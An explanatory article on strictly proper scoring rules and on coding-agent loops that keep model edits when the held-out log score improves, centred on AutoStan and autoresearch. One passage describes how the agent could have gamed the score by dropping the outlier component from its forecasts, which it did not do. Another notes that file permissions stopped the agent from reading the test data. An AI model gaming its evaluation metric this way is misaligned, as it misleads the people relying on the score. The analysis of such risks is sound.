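# Strictly proper scoring rules as the only feedback for automated model improvement

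## How the log score grades a forecast and steers a search

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome or, for a continuous quantity, a probability density over its possible values. A scoring rule is a formula that grades such a forecast numerically once the outcome is known. Weather services, statisticians and machine-learning engineers use scoring rules to compare forecasters and choose between models. One of the most common is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to what happened. The log score is strictly proper, which roughly means that the true probabilities score better on average than any other forecast.

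A scoring rule can also steer an automated search. A program, today often a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands), repeatedly changes a statistical model, checks the score of its forecasts, and uses that score to decide which changes to keep, with no person involved. How much the result can be trusted depends partly on the mathematics of the score and partly on the data used to compute it.

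### The loop

Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, describes a simple version of such a search, in which a coding agent improves Bayesian models, meaning models that combine prior assumptions about unknown quantities with data. Its steps are these:

1. The agent reads the training data and the record of earlier attempts, and edits the model.
2. A script fits the edited model to the training data.
3. The script scores the model's forecasts on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting, and reports the average.
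4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.
5. The agent starts again, and stops after three attempts in a row without improvement or after twenty in all.

The loop needs a single score because step 4 is a yes-or-no decision, and two scores can disagree. An edit might bring the central forecasts closer to the outcomes while making the stated ranges far too narrow, and someone would then have to weigh the gain against the loss. A single score fixes that weighting in advance. Dürr's agent also reads the fitting software's warnings to help diagnose problems with a model, but the held-out score is the only metric in its instructions. Autoresearch, the project that inspired Dürr's, tunes language-model training in the same way, using bits per byte, a rescaled log score.

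A careful search divides its data into three parts. It fits each model to the training data, and scores on the held-out set steer the search. The final test set stays untouched until the search has ended, and then gives one estimate of how good the chosen model is. Many engineers call the held-out set the "validation set", while Dürr calls it the test set. The loop can run without a final test set, so it is easy to leave one out.

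### What makes a scoring rule proper

The theory began with weather forecasters. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that a forecaster could earn a better grade by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what he thought would happen. Brier proposed a score that would remove the temptation. For a yes-or-no event, the modern Brier score is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Brier added the squares for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice today's and run from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

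The general definition needs a little notation. Let P be the forecast, y the outcome and S(P, y) the penalty. If outcomes really come from a distribution Q, write S(P, Q) for the penalty that the forecast P incurs on average. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same distribution. A proper rule never punishes the truth relative to something else. A strictly proper rule also makes every departure from the truth cost something on average. This is the form in which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the definition, with low scores as good ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, so their inequality points the other way; nothing else changes.

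I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, and the word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971, Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and the representation that builds each rule from a convex function still bears his name. Gneiting and Raftery extended that representation to outcomes of any kind, and the 2007 journal version of their report became the standard reference.

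### Why only the truth minimises the log score

For a set of N held-out points, the average log score is the negative log predictive density, or NLPD:

NLPD = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xₙ is the information available to the model when it forecasts point n, yₙ is the outcome, p(yₙ | xₙ) is the density the model gave that outcome, and the logarithm is natural. When outcomes are classes instead of measurements, p is a probability and the score is usually called log loss. A Bayesian model keeps many plausible sets of parameter values, and Dürr's script averages the density over all of them before taking the logarithm. Uncertainty about the parameters therefore widens the forecast, and the score takes that width into account.

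The proof of strict propriety is short. Suppose that outcomes come from a density q and the forecast is p. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

E[−log p(Y)] = −∫ q(y) log q(y) dy + ∫ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) dy

The first term is the entropy of the truth. It measures how unpredictable the outcomes are in themselves, and no choice of p can change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the expected extra log loss from forecasting with p when q is true. What remains is to show that this extra loss is never negative. Since minus the logarithm is a convex function, Jensen's inequality applies (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), and so

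E[−log( p(Y) / q(Y) )] ≥ −log E[ p(Y) / q(Y) ] ≥ −log 1 = 0

The last step holds because the average of p(Y)/q(Y) under q is the total probability that p places where q is positive, which cannot exceed one. Both inequalities are equalities only if p and q are the same. The expected NLPD is therefore the entropy plus a term that is zero only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

A real data set shows only one outcome for each set of circumstances, but with enough of these outcomes, a strictly proper rule can still identify the correct distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel include a theorem for forecasts that depend on predictors. Under a strictly proper rule, the score averaged over pairs of predictor x and outcome y is lowest exactly when the forecast is the correct conditional distribution at practically every x.

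### An example with a normal distribution

Let the truth be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let three forecasts all have the right mean but different standard deviations s. The expected NLPD is then

½ log(2π) + log s + 1/(2s²)

The constant is 0.92. The term log s penalizes width, and the last term penalizes the outcome's distance from the centre, measured in units of the stated width.

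| Standard deviation of forecast | Charge for width | Charge for misses | Expected NLPD | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overconfident) | −0.69 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1 |
| 1 (true) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 2 (underconfident) | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.74 | 1 |

The overconfident forecast, which halves the true standard deviation, lowers the penalty for width by 0.69 but raises the penalty for misses by 1.50. The underconfident one, which doubles it, lowers the penalty for misses by 0.38 but raises the penalty for width by 0.69. Both score worse than a forecast with the true standard deviation, and the overconfident one scores worst. In this sense, as Dürr writes, over- or underconfident predictions cannot "game" the NLPD.

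The best attainable value here is the entropy, 1.42, rather than zero. Nobody knows the entropy of real data. Researchers can compute the oracle score, which is the score of the true data-generating distribution on the same held-out points, only when they simulate the data themselves. The NLPD also depends on units. Recording lengths in metres instead of centimetres multiplies every density by 100 and lowers the NLPD by 4.61 without improving the forecast. Only differences between models scored on the same points and in the same units are informative.

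The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the same for all three forecasts because it compares only the central forecast with the outcome. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the class forecast as most likely occurs, has the same defect. If an event has a true chance of 30%, forecasts of 1%, 30% and 49% all count as "no" and are all right 70% of the time. Both measures are proper but not strictly proper, because the true forecast gets the best expected score but so do many false ones. A search that uses either measure is not rewarded for getting the uncertainty right, so *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) presents proper scores as a systematic way to include the estimated uncertainty in model comparison.

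A score that includes uncertainty can still favour the wrong forecast. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a published criterion for model choice that adds the forecast's variance to its squared error. In the example, its expected value is 1 + s², where s is the forecast's standard deviation, so a search that minimised it would drive the model towards complete certainty. They also show that scoring by the density at the outcome, without the logarithm, can favour a false forecast over the true one. The true normal distribution scores 0.28 on average, while a narrow block of probability around zero scores nearly 0.40.

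### Ranking forecasts that are both wrong

All strictly proper scoring rules give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank other forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, and compare forecasts of 15% and 0.1%. The expected log loss of a forecast f is −0.05 log f − 0.95 log(1 − f), which is 0.095 + 0.154 = 0.249 for 15% and 0.345 + 0.001 = 0.346 for 0.1%, so 15% scores better. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 + (f − 0.05)², which depends only on the distance from 5%, so 0.1% scores better because it is slightly closer.

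| Forecast | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 15% | 0.249 | 0.0575 |
| 0.1% | 0.346 | 0.0499 |

Both rules rank the true probability first, as strictly proper rules must. But log loss ranks 15% above the other wrong forecast, while the Brier score ranks it below. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because these scores are already expected values.

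The reason is that log loss penalizes the same error more heavily when the true probability is near 0 or 1, while the Brier score does not. When a forecast is close to the true probability, its expected penalty is about half the squared error times a weight. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) gives the weight for log loss as 1/(f(1 − f)), where f is the forecast probability. That is 4 at a probability of 50%, 21 at 5% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. For the Brier score, the weight is always 2. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares log loss to what happens to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

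The right ranking depends on what the forecast is for. A bookmaker who offers odds of a thousand to one on something that happens one time in twenty will soon be bankrupt, and should care about log loss. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may not mind either error. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) makes much the same point, that proper scores often favour different imperfect forecasting systems, so choosing a score means deciding which imperfect forecasts one would rather have. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear general criterion for preferring one proper rule to another.

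This matters more for a search than for the theory, because a search rarely has the true distribution among its candidates, so almost every decision to keep or revert an edit compares two wrong models. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) adds that strict propriety gives no general guarantee about forecasts close to the minimum, and that in practice nobody can tell whether a forecast has reached it. Dürr remarks that any other strictly proper rule could replace the NLPD in the loop, such as the continuous ranked probability score, which gives credit for probability placed near the outcome. This would work in principle, since the true distribution would remain the target, but the agent might keep edits it would otherwise have reverted and end with a different model.

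A good average score is also poor evidence about rare extremes, such as floods larger than any in the held-out data, because a forecast can score well and still get the tail wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, for proper scoring rules under weak conditions, for any distribution on the real line there is another whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best but whose tail behaves differently.

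### Propriety does not prevent overfitting

Held-out data protect against overfitting, though people often credit the scoring rule. Minimising the log score on the training data is maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting, and it can overfit badly. For example, a model could place a very narrow normal curve on each training point and nothing anywhere else. As the curves get narrower, the density at the training points grows without limit, so the training NLPD falls without limit, even though the rule is strictly proper. The model would score terribly on fresh data, which fall between the curves.

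Root-mean-square error is not strictly proper, but on held-out data it will still reveal a curve overfitted to pass through every training point. Strict propriety and fresh data therefore serve separate purposes. Strict propriety ensures that reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, and fresh data make the measured average a fair estimate of that expected score.

The held-out score is a fair estimate of how a model will score on new data if someone fixed the model before looking at that score, but less so if the search selected the model for it. When a search uses earlier scores on a held-out set to choose the next model, which engineers call adaptive reuse, each round makes the held-out set a little more like training data. The scoring rule can't prevent this, so a final check needs a separate test set that the search never uses.

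### What the argument needs

A lower held-out NLPD is guaranteed to mean a better forecast only if the forecasts are normalised and the held-out data set is large enough, independent of the search, and drawn from the situation of interest.

A forecast is normalised if its probabilities, over everything that could happen, add up to one. This condition is the first equation in Brier's paper, and Gneiting and Raftery define propriety only for genuine probability distributions. The proof above used it in the step from total probability to log 1. If a program doubles every density it reports, its NLPD drops by 0.69 although its forecasts are no better. The log score is particularly vulnerable to such errors because it is local, meaning it uses only the density at the actual outcome. According to Gneiting and Raftery, every proper local rule is essentially the log score, under some regularity conditions.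 Locality makes the NLPD easy to compute, since a script needs only one number per held-out point, but those numbers don't show whether the whole distribution adds up to one, so somebody has to check that separately.

The smaller the difference one wants to detect, the more held-out data one needs. MacKay gives an example using the Brier score, in which an event has a true chance of 50% and one forecaster says 50% while another is ten percentage points off. The first scores 0.25 every time. The second averages 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. The worse forecaster still comes out ahead about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. These probabilities are nearly the same for log loss. MacKay himself won his department's forecasting tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002 in average Brier score. His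 rule of thumb requires a margin of about 0.02, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

Luck matters more in a search, because the search compares many models and keeps the one with the best score. That score overstates how good the model is, and the amount of overstatement is called selection bias. MacKay also points out that a winner-takes-all prize undermines a proper score, because players who are behind near the end do better by gambling on extreme forecasts than by stating what they believe. The rule "keep it if the score is lower" has the same form as that prize, although a model has no motive to gamble. Of two equally good models, the one with the more erratic score is more likely to score exceptionally low by chance. This advantage shrinks with plenty of held-out data, because average scores vary less.

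A held-out score is most clearly not independent of the search when the agent can read the answers. Dürr prevented this with file permissions that let the agent run the scoring script but not open it or the data behind it. Permissions do not stop the slower leak through the scores, each of which carries some information about the held-out points. The language model may also have seen the data during its own training, so Dürr used unpublished synthetic data with neutral column names in most of the experiments.

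The last condition concerns Q, the process that generated the held-out data. A proper score rewards forecasts that match that process, so if the data come from summer and the model will run in winter, the search will approach the best forecast for summer. Scores from different situations are also not comparable. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always states the local frequency has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same method has an expected score of 0.09, with no more skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore restrict direct comparison to forecasts of the same set of cases, so the loop must score the old and new models on the same held-out points.

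## AutoStan: a coding agent that improves Bayesian models by their held-out score

AutoStan, which Dürr released in March 2026, is named after Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. A Stan program specifies how the data depend on unknown parameters and which parameter values were plausible before anyone saw the data. Stan then works out which values are plausible given the data. This "posterior" distribution rarely has a simple formula, so Stan draws thousands of sets of parameter values from it at random. To draw them, it simulates a particle moving through the space of possible values, usually in four separate runs called chains.

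Stan prints diagnostics that help reveal when sampling has failed. As Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* explains, a "divergence" means that the simulation moved in steps too coarse for some part of the posterior and may have missed it. R-hat compares the chains and rises above 1 when they differ. Stan's developers fully trust a sample only if R-hat is below 1.01. The effective sample size is roughly the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. The developers recommend at least 400 for final results from four chains.

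### The instructions and the reward

Dürr gave the job to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, along with a 56-line text file of general instructions and a short description of each data set that explained the columns. Dürr instructed the agent to start with a deliberately simple model, give a reason for every change, and think like a statistician, with no random tinkering. The file also lists things to try, including tighter priors, extra levels of grouping and other noise distributions such as Student's t. These hints are generic, but they include several of the edits the agent later made.

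The agent's program had to output the log density of each hidden test outcome, and the scoring script averaged these values. Nothing in the loop checked that they came from a normalised forecast.

Dürr calls the NLPD the sole reward but also calls the sampler's diagnostics essential. These descriptions are compatible because the score measures a model as Stan sampled it. A good model can score badly if sampling fails, and the score alone doesn't reveal the cause. The diagnostics help the agent decide whether to drop an idea or write it differently, but they have no formal role in the decision to keep an edit. The file's instructions are to read the score and the diagnostics and then decide, with no set limit on R-hat or divergences.

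### The large regression run, edit by edit

For the main experiment, Dürr simulated 500 training points and 200 test points from the curve 2 sin(1.2x) + 0.3x. The standard deviation of the noise varied between 0.3 and 1.1, with its peak at x = 3. About 6% of the training points were outliers, 10 to 15 units away. The agent saw two columns named "predictor" and "response" and knew nothing about the formula. It tried 14 edits and kept eight:

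| Edit | What the agent changed | NLPD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline: straight line, normal noise | 2.159 | |
| 1 | Cubic curve, Student-t noise | 1.318 | 0.841 |
| 2 | Sine wave of fixed frequency plus a straight line | 1.306 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Noise level may rise or fall steadily with x | 1.295 | 0.011 |
| 5 | Noise level may also peak | 1.285 | 0.010 |
| 7 | Frequency of the wave estimated from the data | 1.284 | 0.001 |
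| 8 | Separate component for outliers | 1.264 | 0.021 |
| 9 | Width of the outlier component fixed | 1.233 | 0.031 |
| 11 | More flexible curve for the noise level | 1.226 | 0.007 |

The first edit brought 90% of the total gain. It replaced the normal distribution with Student's t and the straight line with a cubic curve, so the score doesn't show how much each change contributed. If 6% of the points lie 12 units away, a normal distribution needs a standard deviation of about 3 to fit them, several times the true noise, and its forecasts are then far too vague for all the other points. Student's t has heavier tails, so it can allow for the extreme points and stay narrow in the middle.

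The agent came closest to a discovery in edit 7, when it estimated the frequency from the data instead of using its earlier guess of π/3, or about 1.05. The estimate was about 1.2, which is the true value, but the NLPD improved by only 0.001, the smallest gain in the run.

Edits 8 and 9 dealt with the outliers directly. In the new model, each point belonged to the main curve with a probability of about 90% and otherwise to a wide normal distribution. Such mixtures are hard to sample because the two components can swap roles between chains. The agent solved this problem by fixing the standard deviation of the outlier component at 10. When it tried to estimate that standard deviation again in edit 10, the NLPD jumped to 1.353 and R-hat reached 1.52. The agent could see from these values that the sampling had failed, so it reverted the edit. The next three edits also failed, and the run ended.

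AutoStan's final NLPD was 1.226, compared with an oracle score of 1.144. TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make forecasts from small tables of data, scored 1.250. Dürr says TabPFN scored worse than AutoStan because it widened its forecasts near the outliers instead of isolating them. The comparison slightly favours AutoStan, because 1.226 is the best of its 15 scores on those test points, whereas TabPFN's score was not selected this way. On a smaller version of the problem, with 68 training points and 30 test points, TabPFN scored slightly better than AutoStan, 1.120 against 1.124.

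### A test set without outliers

The test data for this problem contained no outliers, so a model that reserves 10% of its probability for them incurs a penalty of −log 0.9, or about 0.105, on nearly every test point. The outlier component was still worth including because it stopped the training outliers from distorting the rest of the fit.

The search could have exploited this. If the agent had fitted the mixture and then deleted the outlier component from the forecasts, the NLPD would have fallen by about 0.105, more than the combined gain from all the edits after the first (0.093). The loop would have kept that change, and the resulting model would have treated the next outlier as practically impossible. The agent could not see the test data and didn't try this.

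Whether deleting the outlier component would be a mistake depends on what the forecasts are for. If they are meant to predict clean measurements, the test set is suitable and the component is unnecessary. But a test set of clean measurements is the wrong one for judging forecasts of raw measurements like the training data, and no scoring rule can correct that.

### The other data sets

Dürr reports six runs. "Grouped" data come from 20 groups that differ in their mean, and "varying slopes" data from 15 groups that each follow their own straight line. The Bundesliga data are the 2024/25 football scores from Germany's top division, with the first 23 matchdays for training and the last 11 for testing.

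| Data | Training / test points | Edits tried / kept | First NLPD | Best NLPD | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, small | 68 / 30 | 8 / 3 | 2.2482 | 1.1244 | 0.9443 |
| Regression, large | 500 / 200 | 14 / 8 | 2.1589 | 1.2256 | 1.1442 |
| Grouped, small | 160 / 40 | 3 / 0 | 1.4999 | 1.4999 | 1.4935 |
| Grouped, large | 800 / 200 | 7 / 4 | 1.4036 | 1.4014 | 1.4039 |
| Varying slopes | 300 / 75 | 13 / 7 | 1.8178 | 1.2738 | 1.2627 |
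| Bundesliga | 207 / 99 | 12 / 4 | 1.5663 | 1.5432 | unknown |

The large gains are convincing, but the small ones are less so. In the varying-slopes run, the first edit gave each group its own line, which is how Dürr had generated the data, and lowered the NLPD by 0.509. In the small grouped run, the baseline already had the right structure, and the agent rightly kept none of its three changes.

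### Improvements that the true process rules out

In the large grouped run, the final model scored 1.4014, slightly better than the oracle's 1.4039. No forecast can beat the true distribution on average, so the difference must come from the particular 200 test points, as Dürr acknowledges.

The four edits that the agent kept improved the held-out score by a total of 0.0022. The first rewrote the model in an equivalent form that is sometimes easier to sample, so its gain of 0.0001 does not reflect a better model. The next two gave each group its own noise level and replaced normal noise with Student's t, although the true noise was normal and the same in every group. The fourth tightened the priors.

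The agent later switched back to normal noise as a check, and the NLPD rose by 0.0020. Dürr's table lists this as confirmation that Student's t helps. But the check used the same 200 points, so any chance advantage Student's t had in the first comparison was also present in the second.

The baseline also benefited from chance. It had to estimate each group's mean from 40 observations, so the variance of a good forecast is about 1 + 1/40 instead of 1. On fresh data, such a model should score worse than the oracle by half the logarithm of that variance, or about 0.012, but the baseline was already 0.0003 ahead. With 200 test points, a deviation this large from the expected gap is ordinary, and it is more than five times the gain from the whole search.

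Dürr also attributes a feature of the varying-slopes model to the test set. After the first edit, the NLPD was 1.309. A correct model that has to estimate an intercept and a slope for each group from 20 observations should score about 0.05 worse than the oracle, at 1.313, so the agent had probably already reached the score of a correct model. It kept six more edits, which lowered the NLPD by another 0.035. They added correlations, heavier tails, separate noise levels, curvature, and finally a slope that changes at x = 0, although the true lines are straight. The test set had only 75 points, five for each group, and someone who read the final program to learn about the data would wrongly conclude that the lines bend.

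No such check is possible for the Bundesliga run, because the true process is unknown. The last accepted edit gave every team its own home advantage. Dürr plots these estimates, which are highest for Dortmund, Freiburg and Bayern. The edit improved the NLPD by 0.0028 over 99 matches, which is weak evidence that home advantage differs between teams, though it may well differ.

### How much a search can gain by luck

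Some arithmetic shows how large the gains from luck can be. Suppose the agent tries K changes to a model, none of which has any real value. For each test point, take the log score under the old model minus the log score under the new one. These differences average zero in the long run, but they vary from point to point with some standard deviation s. Over n test points, the apparent gain is then roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation s/√n. The agent sees K such gains. If they are independent, the best one is on average

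s/√n × (expected maximum of K standard normal values).

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use this kind of calculation to estimate and correct the bias. The expected maximum grows slowly with K, from 1.35 for 7 changes to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

If s = 0.05, the two models typically differ by about 5% in the density they give to an outcome. With n = 200, the best of K = 20 worthless changes then appears to gain 0.05/√200 × 1.87, or about 0.0066, which is three times the total gain of the large grouped run.

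The value of s is an assumption because Dürr's tables give only averages, and the edits in that run may have moved the scores less. The agent also tried only 7 edits in that run, not 20. But even with K = 7, an s of 0.023 would be enough to produce a gain of 0.0022 from edits that don't improve the model.

The formula treats the K changes as alternatives to a single starting model, but AutoStan builds each edit on the last one it kept, so lucky gains can accumulate. If worthless edits each shift the scores independently of earlier ones, the loop keeps about half of them, and each edit tried adds 0.40 × s/√n to the apparent gain on average. Twenty edits would then add about 0.028. McLatchie and Vehtari also expect the bias to compound when a search makes successive selections.

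The stopping rule gives limited protection. If a worthless edit looks like an improvement half the time, it takes 14 edits on average to get three failures in a row, ignoring the cap on total edits.

Noise in test scores also limits loops that improve prompts or agent software. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies searches that keep a rewritten instruction if a language model answers more test questions correctly with it. In its experiments, the difference in correctness between the old and new instructions had a variance of 0.03 to 0.2 per question. With 200 questions, this gives a standard error of one to three percentage points of accuracy, so smaller improvements are hard to distinguish from noise.

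*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that accepted any change that raised accuracy on held-out questions. In one run that started at 88% accuracy, the loop accepted five changes in a row. Some were real improvements, but the rule could also accept a change that gained one percentage point by correcting seven answers and making six others wrong.

McLatchie and Vehtari note that the winning score can be too optimistic even when the chosen model is little worse than the alternatives. Student-t noise with enough degrees of freedom is nearly normal, so the final grouped model probably forecasts about as well as the baseline. The harm is mostly to interpretation, because the program contains structure that the data don't support.

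### Adding a standard error to the rule

AutoStan accepts any edit that lowers the average held-out score. A stricter loop would also compute how uncertain the improvement is. The scoring script already has the log density of every test point, so it only needs to save these values for the current model and subtract them, point by point, from the new model's. The standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives the equivalent formula for the total gain.

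Pairing the points makes this comparison precise enough to be useful. With normal noise, the log score of one point has a standard deviation of 0.71 even under the true model, so an average over 200 points has a standard error of 0.05. If the script treated the two averages as independent, it could not detect a gain much below 0.1. But an outcome that scores poorly under one model usually scores poorly under the other, and subtracting the scores point by point removes most of this shared variation. With s = 0.05, the standard error of the difference is 0.0035. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" and recommends paired comparisons whenever two language models answer the same questions.

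Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry model radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses, with and without a measurement of the uranium in each county's soil. Including uranium improves the total log score by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1, which is 0.011 per house with a standard error of 0.006. The gain from a useful predictor is thus only about two standard errors, even with more than four times as many points as AutoStan's largest test sets. The implied s is about 0.17, so the 0.05 assumed above isn't too high, at least for edits that change the forecasts noticeably.

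This uncertainty comes from the limited number of data points, so longer sampling does not remove it. In the large regression run, Dürr used 30,000 draws per chain to make the NLPD more precise, and some iterations took about 50 minutes. The large number of draws reduced the sampler's noise, but the test set still had 200 points.

One rule would be to keep an edit only if it improves the score by more than two standard errors. A worthless edit would then pass about 2% of the time instead of half the time. In the large grouped run, the biggest single gain was 0.0010, which would pass only if s were below 0.007, so the agent would most likely have kept its baseline, the model with the true structure. The rule would also reject small real improvements, and might well have rejected the edit that recovered the true frequency in the regression run.

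A threshold of two standard errors is still not quite high enough for a long search, since with 20 worthless edits there is a 37% chance that at least one passes. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors reduces this chance to about 5%.

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, find that the usual formula often underestimates the standard error in cross-validation. The formula is least reliable when the two models make similar predictions, when there are few data, or when the data contain outliers that the models ignore. A fresh test set avoids some of the difficulties of cross-validation, but its error distribution can also be far from normal when the sample is small. Late edits in a search often change the forecasts very little, so the models being compared make similar predictions. Because the standard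 error is less reliable for such models, McLatchie and Vehtari advise extra care when two models differ by less than about 4 in total log score. On 200 test points, that is 0.02 per point, and only three of the eight accepted edits in the large regression run improved the score by more than that.

### What Dürr and Vehtari make of it

Dürr discusses the risk that repeated scoring will fit the model to the test set, and suggests using cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time, which would take more computation. Cross-validation would test the model on every point, which reduces the noise, but the search would still reuse the same data. A new test set would remove any advantage the current model gained by luck on the old one, provided that the script also scored that model on the new points.

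Dürr's other answer is that Stan code is readable, so a reviewer can judge whether each change reflects a statistical insight or an adaptation to the test set. This is hardly possible with a neural network. The varying-slopes run shows the limits of this advantage. A slope that changes at zero would be plausible in real data, but Dürr knew it was false because he had written the simulation. A reviewer of real data would have only the program and a slightly better score to go on.

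Dürr presented AutoStan on the Stan forum as a "rough write-up of an experiment more than a polished paper". Aki Vehtari, a co-author of several of the papers above, replied that he was not surprised it worked, given how many case studies and code repositories about such models already exist. He used Claude to write and edit Stan code, but not in a fully automated way. He would want to see the scores of intermediate models, and would probably give the agent more context and name components for it to test. He saw two problems with full automation, overfitting and a loss of explainability when the data provide little information about a model's components, and recalled that both had been obvious years earlier in the Automatic Statistician, a project to automate statistical modelling. He thought agents could speed up exploring models, but people would still need to understand the results, since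 agents "do make silly things, too".

Dürr answered that AutoStan logs every intermediate score. He thought that the held-out NLPD might deal with overfitting "to some degree" and that explainability was the harder problem.

### Familiar problems and single runs

Another forum user remarked that the problems were all "fairly standard modeling tasks" and proposed using real data with a hidden structure that takes more reasoning to find. Dürr had already removed the names from a football data set, but Claude still recognised the sport in the first iteration from the 18 teams and scores between 0 and 7. The formulas behind the simulated data were unpublished, but grouped means and varying slopes are textbook material. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how well the loop would work on a problem where the agent has no familiar model to adapt.

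Dürr also reports only one run for each data set and size. Agents make different choices on each run, so one success does not show how often the method works.

Tedesco and Finazzi (2026), in *Agentic Distributional Regression*, tested a related method much more widely. Their agent receives only training data, decides how to validate its models, and returns a short program built from a library of probability distributions. The researchers then score the program on data not used in the search. Their simplest simulation alone had 400 runs, with two language models. To rule out memorisation, they also collected page views and edits for 1,000 random Wikipedia articles, over a period that ended after the agent's training. Claude Opus 5.5 had a better average log score on the held-out articles than a standard kernel method (2.50 against 2.74), and it was better in all five parts of the data.

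Repeated runs gave less uniform results. Tedesco and Finazzi ran the same agent five times on a simulated data set whose outcomes formed a ring and two blobs. Three of the resulting programs recovered the ring and the blobs, with errors of 0.19 to 0.20 on a measure of distance from the true distribution. The fourth nearly did, with an error of 0.27. The fifth described a set of nested rings and had an error of 0.87. The agent's median error was lower than the 0.28 of a competing neural network, but its mean error was higher.

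Tedesco and Finazzi also prove a guarantee for choosing among M finished candidates by their average log score on m independent validation points. Under some conditions on the tails of the scores, the chosen model is nearly as good as the best candidate, with a shortfall at most on the order of √(log M / m). The guarantee holds only if the agent builds all the candidates without using the validation data. They state that it does not cover an agent that uses validation scores to propose new models, as AutoStan does after its first score.

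## Autoresearch: language-model training tuned by bits per byte

Autoresearch, the project that inspired AutoStan, uses the same kind of loop to improve the training of small language models. Andrej Karpathy released it in March 2026. Its held-out set is a large text file instead of 200 simulated points, so overfitting to the test data is much less of a risk. Training noise and the short time limit cause other problems.

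### One file, five minutes, one number

The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes the project's three important files. A person writes the agent's instructions in the first. The agent edits only the second, which contains the neural network and its training procedure. The third prepares the data and stays fixed so experiments remain comparable. By default it downloads ten of as many as 6,542 files of training text, known as shards, according to *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code. The validation shard is always the same.

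Each experiment trains a new model for exactly five minutes and then measures its bits per byte on the validation shard. If the result is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it.

Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* points out that the fixed training time makes all changes comparable, from a new architecture to a different batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates). Because the limit is on time rather than text, a model can score well by learning more from each passage or by getting through more passages. The results also depend on the hardware, since a faster processor allows more training in five minutes, and a different script might then score best.

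### From log loss to bits per byte

A language model forecasts text one token at a time. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces, often words or parts of words. In Raschka's (2026) example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, "I really like chocolate", the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The average log loss over all tokens is the log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

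Suppose that a text has B bytes (in plain English, one byte per character) and that the tokeniser cuts it into T tokens. The total log loss is

L = −Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

and the two averages are

log-perplexity = L / T

bits per byte = L / (B × log 2)

Dividing by log 2, or 0.693, converts natural logarithms to base 2.

Log-perplexity can't fairly compare models with different tokenisers, because it divides the total loss by T, the number of tokens. Suppose one tokeniser cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. If the first model loses an average of 2.8 nats per token and the second loses 3.5, the first looks much better. But both have a total loss of 700 nats, so they gave the whole text the same probability. The second model's tokens were harder to predict because each covered more text on average. Both models score 1.01 bits per byte, because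 B, the number of bytes, does not depend on the tokeniser.

This works because multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sequence, so L is the log loss for the text as a single outcome. Strictly, L is the loss for one way of splitting the text into tokens. A model may also give some probability to other splits, so bits per byte can slightly overstate the loss for the text itself. The comparison still requires that models be scored on the same text and that their probabilities be normalised.

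Within an autoresearch session, bits per byte and log-perplexity rank the candidates identically, because the 8,192-entry tokeniser is in the fixed part of the code. Dividing by bytes becomes useful when somebody compares results across projects or rebuilds the tokeniser.

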